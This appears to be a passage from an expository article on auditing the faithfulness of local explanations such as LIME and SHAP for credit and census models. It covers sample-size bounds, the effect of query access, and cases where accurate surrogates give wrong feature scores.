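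On real data, LIME's regions were typically wider than SHAP's, but LIME's explanation could still be inaccurate for a particular person. For one example from a credit data set, LIME's surrogate missed the accuracy threshold even at the input it was explaining, while SHAP's had a certified region. Dhurandhar and colleagues also used the regions to decide where an explanation could be reused. On the credit data, certifying some LIME explanations and reusing them for nearby applicants took about 80% fewer queries than running LIME for everyone.

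### An auditor who cannot query the model

Applicants who distrust a bank may have only their own files, decisions and explanations to compare. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many applicants' data an auditor needs to check the explanations using only this information.

In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least γ. The estimate counts as accurate if it is within ε₂ of that share, allowing γ to shift by a factor of 1 ± ε₁.

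How hard it is to measure faithfulness depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. In a sample of n people, about nλ fall into a region of that size. If the only one who does is the person who received the explanation, the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

Combining weak evidence from many regions does not always help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for every auditor there are a classifier and an explainer for which the audit fails with probability at least 1/3 whenever

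n ≤ c₀ / ( t × λ^(1 − c₁t) )

Here t is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof randomizes the classifier so that a few people from one region reveal nothing about which one the bank uses. It covers γ below 1/3, tolerances below 1/48 and λ below ε₂², and excludes some distributions with concentrated values. The proof uses simple explanations, in which the region is a box and the decision is the same everywhere inside it.

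They also give an auditor that succeeds, up to logarithmic factors, with

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other. Both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 and γ = ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is already one million people.

More features can force the regions to shrink. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider people spread evenly over three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or uses a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

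The example depends on a curved boundary. If the model is linear, one explanation can cover everyone and λ is 1, whatever the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect tiny regions for image explanations but think box-shaped explanations of tabular data with few features can be audited. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores come with neither a region nor a local classifier.

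Small regions are also a problem for explainers that fit surrogates to a fixed set of n real people instead of fresh queries. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021), the bound on a surrogate's error for new people contains a factor between 1 and √n that grows as neighbourhoods overlap less. At √n, more data no longer improves the bound. In tests on neural networks with a suitable neighbourhood size, the factor grew roughly as n^0.2. The term containing it then shrinks as about n^(−0.3), so halving it takes about ten times as many people.

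### What query access changes

If an auditor can query the model and generate realistic inputs in an explanation's region, 738 queries are enough to estimate that explanation's local loss to within 0.05. This holds however small λ is, because the auditor does not have to wait for other applicants to fall into the region. Estimating the average local loss over all explanations also takes 738 queries, one from the region of each of 738 random people. This average does not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead count the explanations whose local loss is above a threshold.

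Generating realistic inputs may be the hard part. Suppose the model approves half of the possible files in a region and refuses the other half. Queries reveal which files are in each half, but not how many real applicants have files in each. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Conditional Averages* that estimating the average decision in every person's neighbourhood can be impossible from any finite sample, even if the classifier is fully known, because the distribution of people is unknown.

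The sample size in the theorem grows with the size of the largest set of people who are outside each other's neighbourhoods and who each have a neighbour with the opposite decision. This number is large when there are many small, separate regions that each contain both decisions. If every neighbourhood contains the whole population, the number is at most 1 and a small sample is enough.

Inventing inputs avoids the shortage of data, but it measures faithfulness on inputs that may not resemble real ones. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of census records, about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. An explanation could do well on those records but badly on real ones.

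The table compares what each method assumes.

| Property | Inputs it covers | Access | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | Any distribution the user can sample | Model queries | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) |
| Consistency and sufficiency | Real people who share an explanation, or to whom it applies | Decisions and explanations | Grows with the number of distinct explanations |
| Soft stability | The explained input with up to r features added to the selection | Model queries | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) |
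| Ecertify, every point accurate | A cube around the input | Model queries | About ln(1/δ)/F, with F unknown |
| Audit of local loss | Real people in each explanation's region | Decisions, regions and local classifiers | Roughly 1/λ |

A result for one population may not hold for another. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners and estimated the consistency of four explainers in each. Anchors, which gives box-shaped explanations, had the highest consistency in one group (0.93), while rounded SHAP scores had the highest in the other (0.89).

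### Accurate surrogates with wrong scores

None of these properties guarantees that the feature scores are right. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.5 for savings, and savings vary independently of the other features with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the chosen region. A surrogate that gives savings a score of zero but is otherwise correct has a mean squared disagreement of 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025. Its typical error is 0.05, which many users would accept.

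Related features cause a larger problem. If income and savings always rise and fall together in the region, a surrogate that uses only savings can perfectly reproduce a model that uses only income. For KernelSHAP, a surrogate close to the best fit has scores close to the Shapley values, but this relies on masks that vary the features in every combination. Even with such masks, fidelity can improve while every score stays the same. In the loan example, this happens when the surrogate's intercept is lowered from 0.2 to 0.125, which halves the mean squared disagreement over the eight masks from 0.011 to 0.006.

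Burger found similar ambiguity in a random forest trained on census data. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME surrogates to samples of similar records, then shuffled some or all of the columns to break the relations between features and fitted them again. The top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases after shuffling, compared with 8% with a new, unshuffled sample. The mean squared disagreement on nearby people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout, so comparing these errors could not establish which ranking was right.
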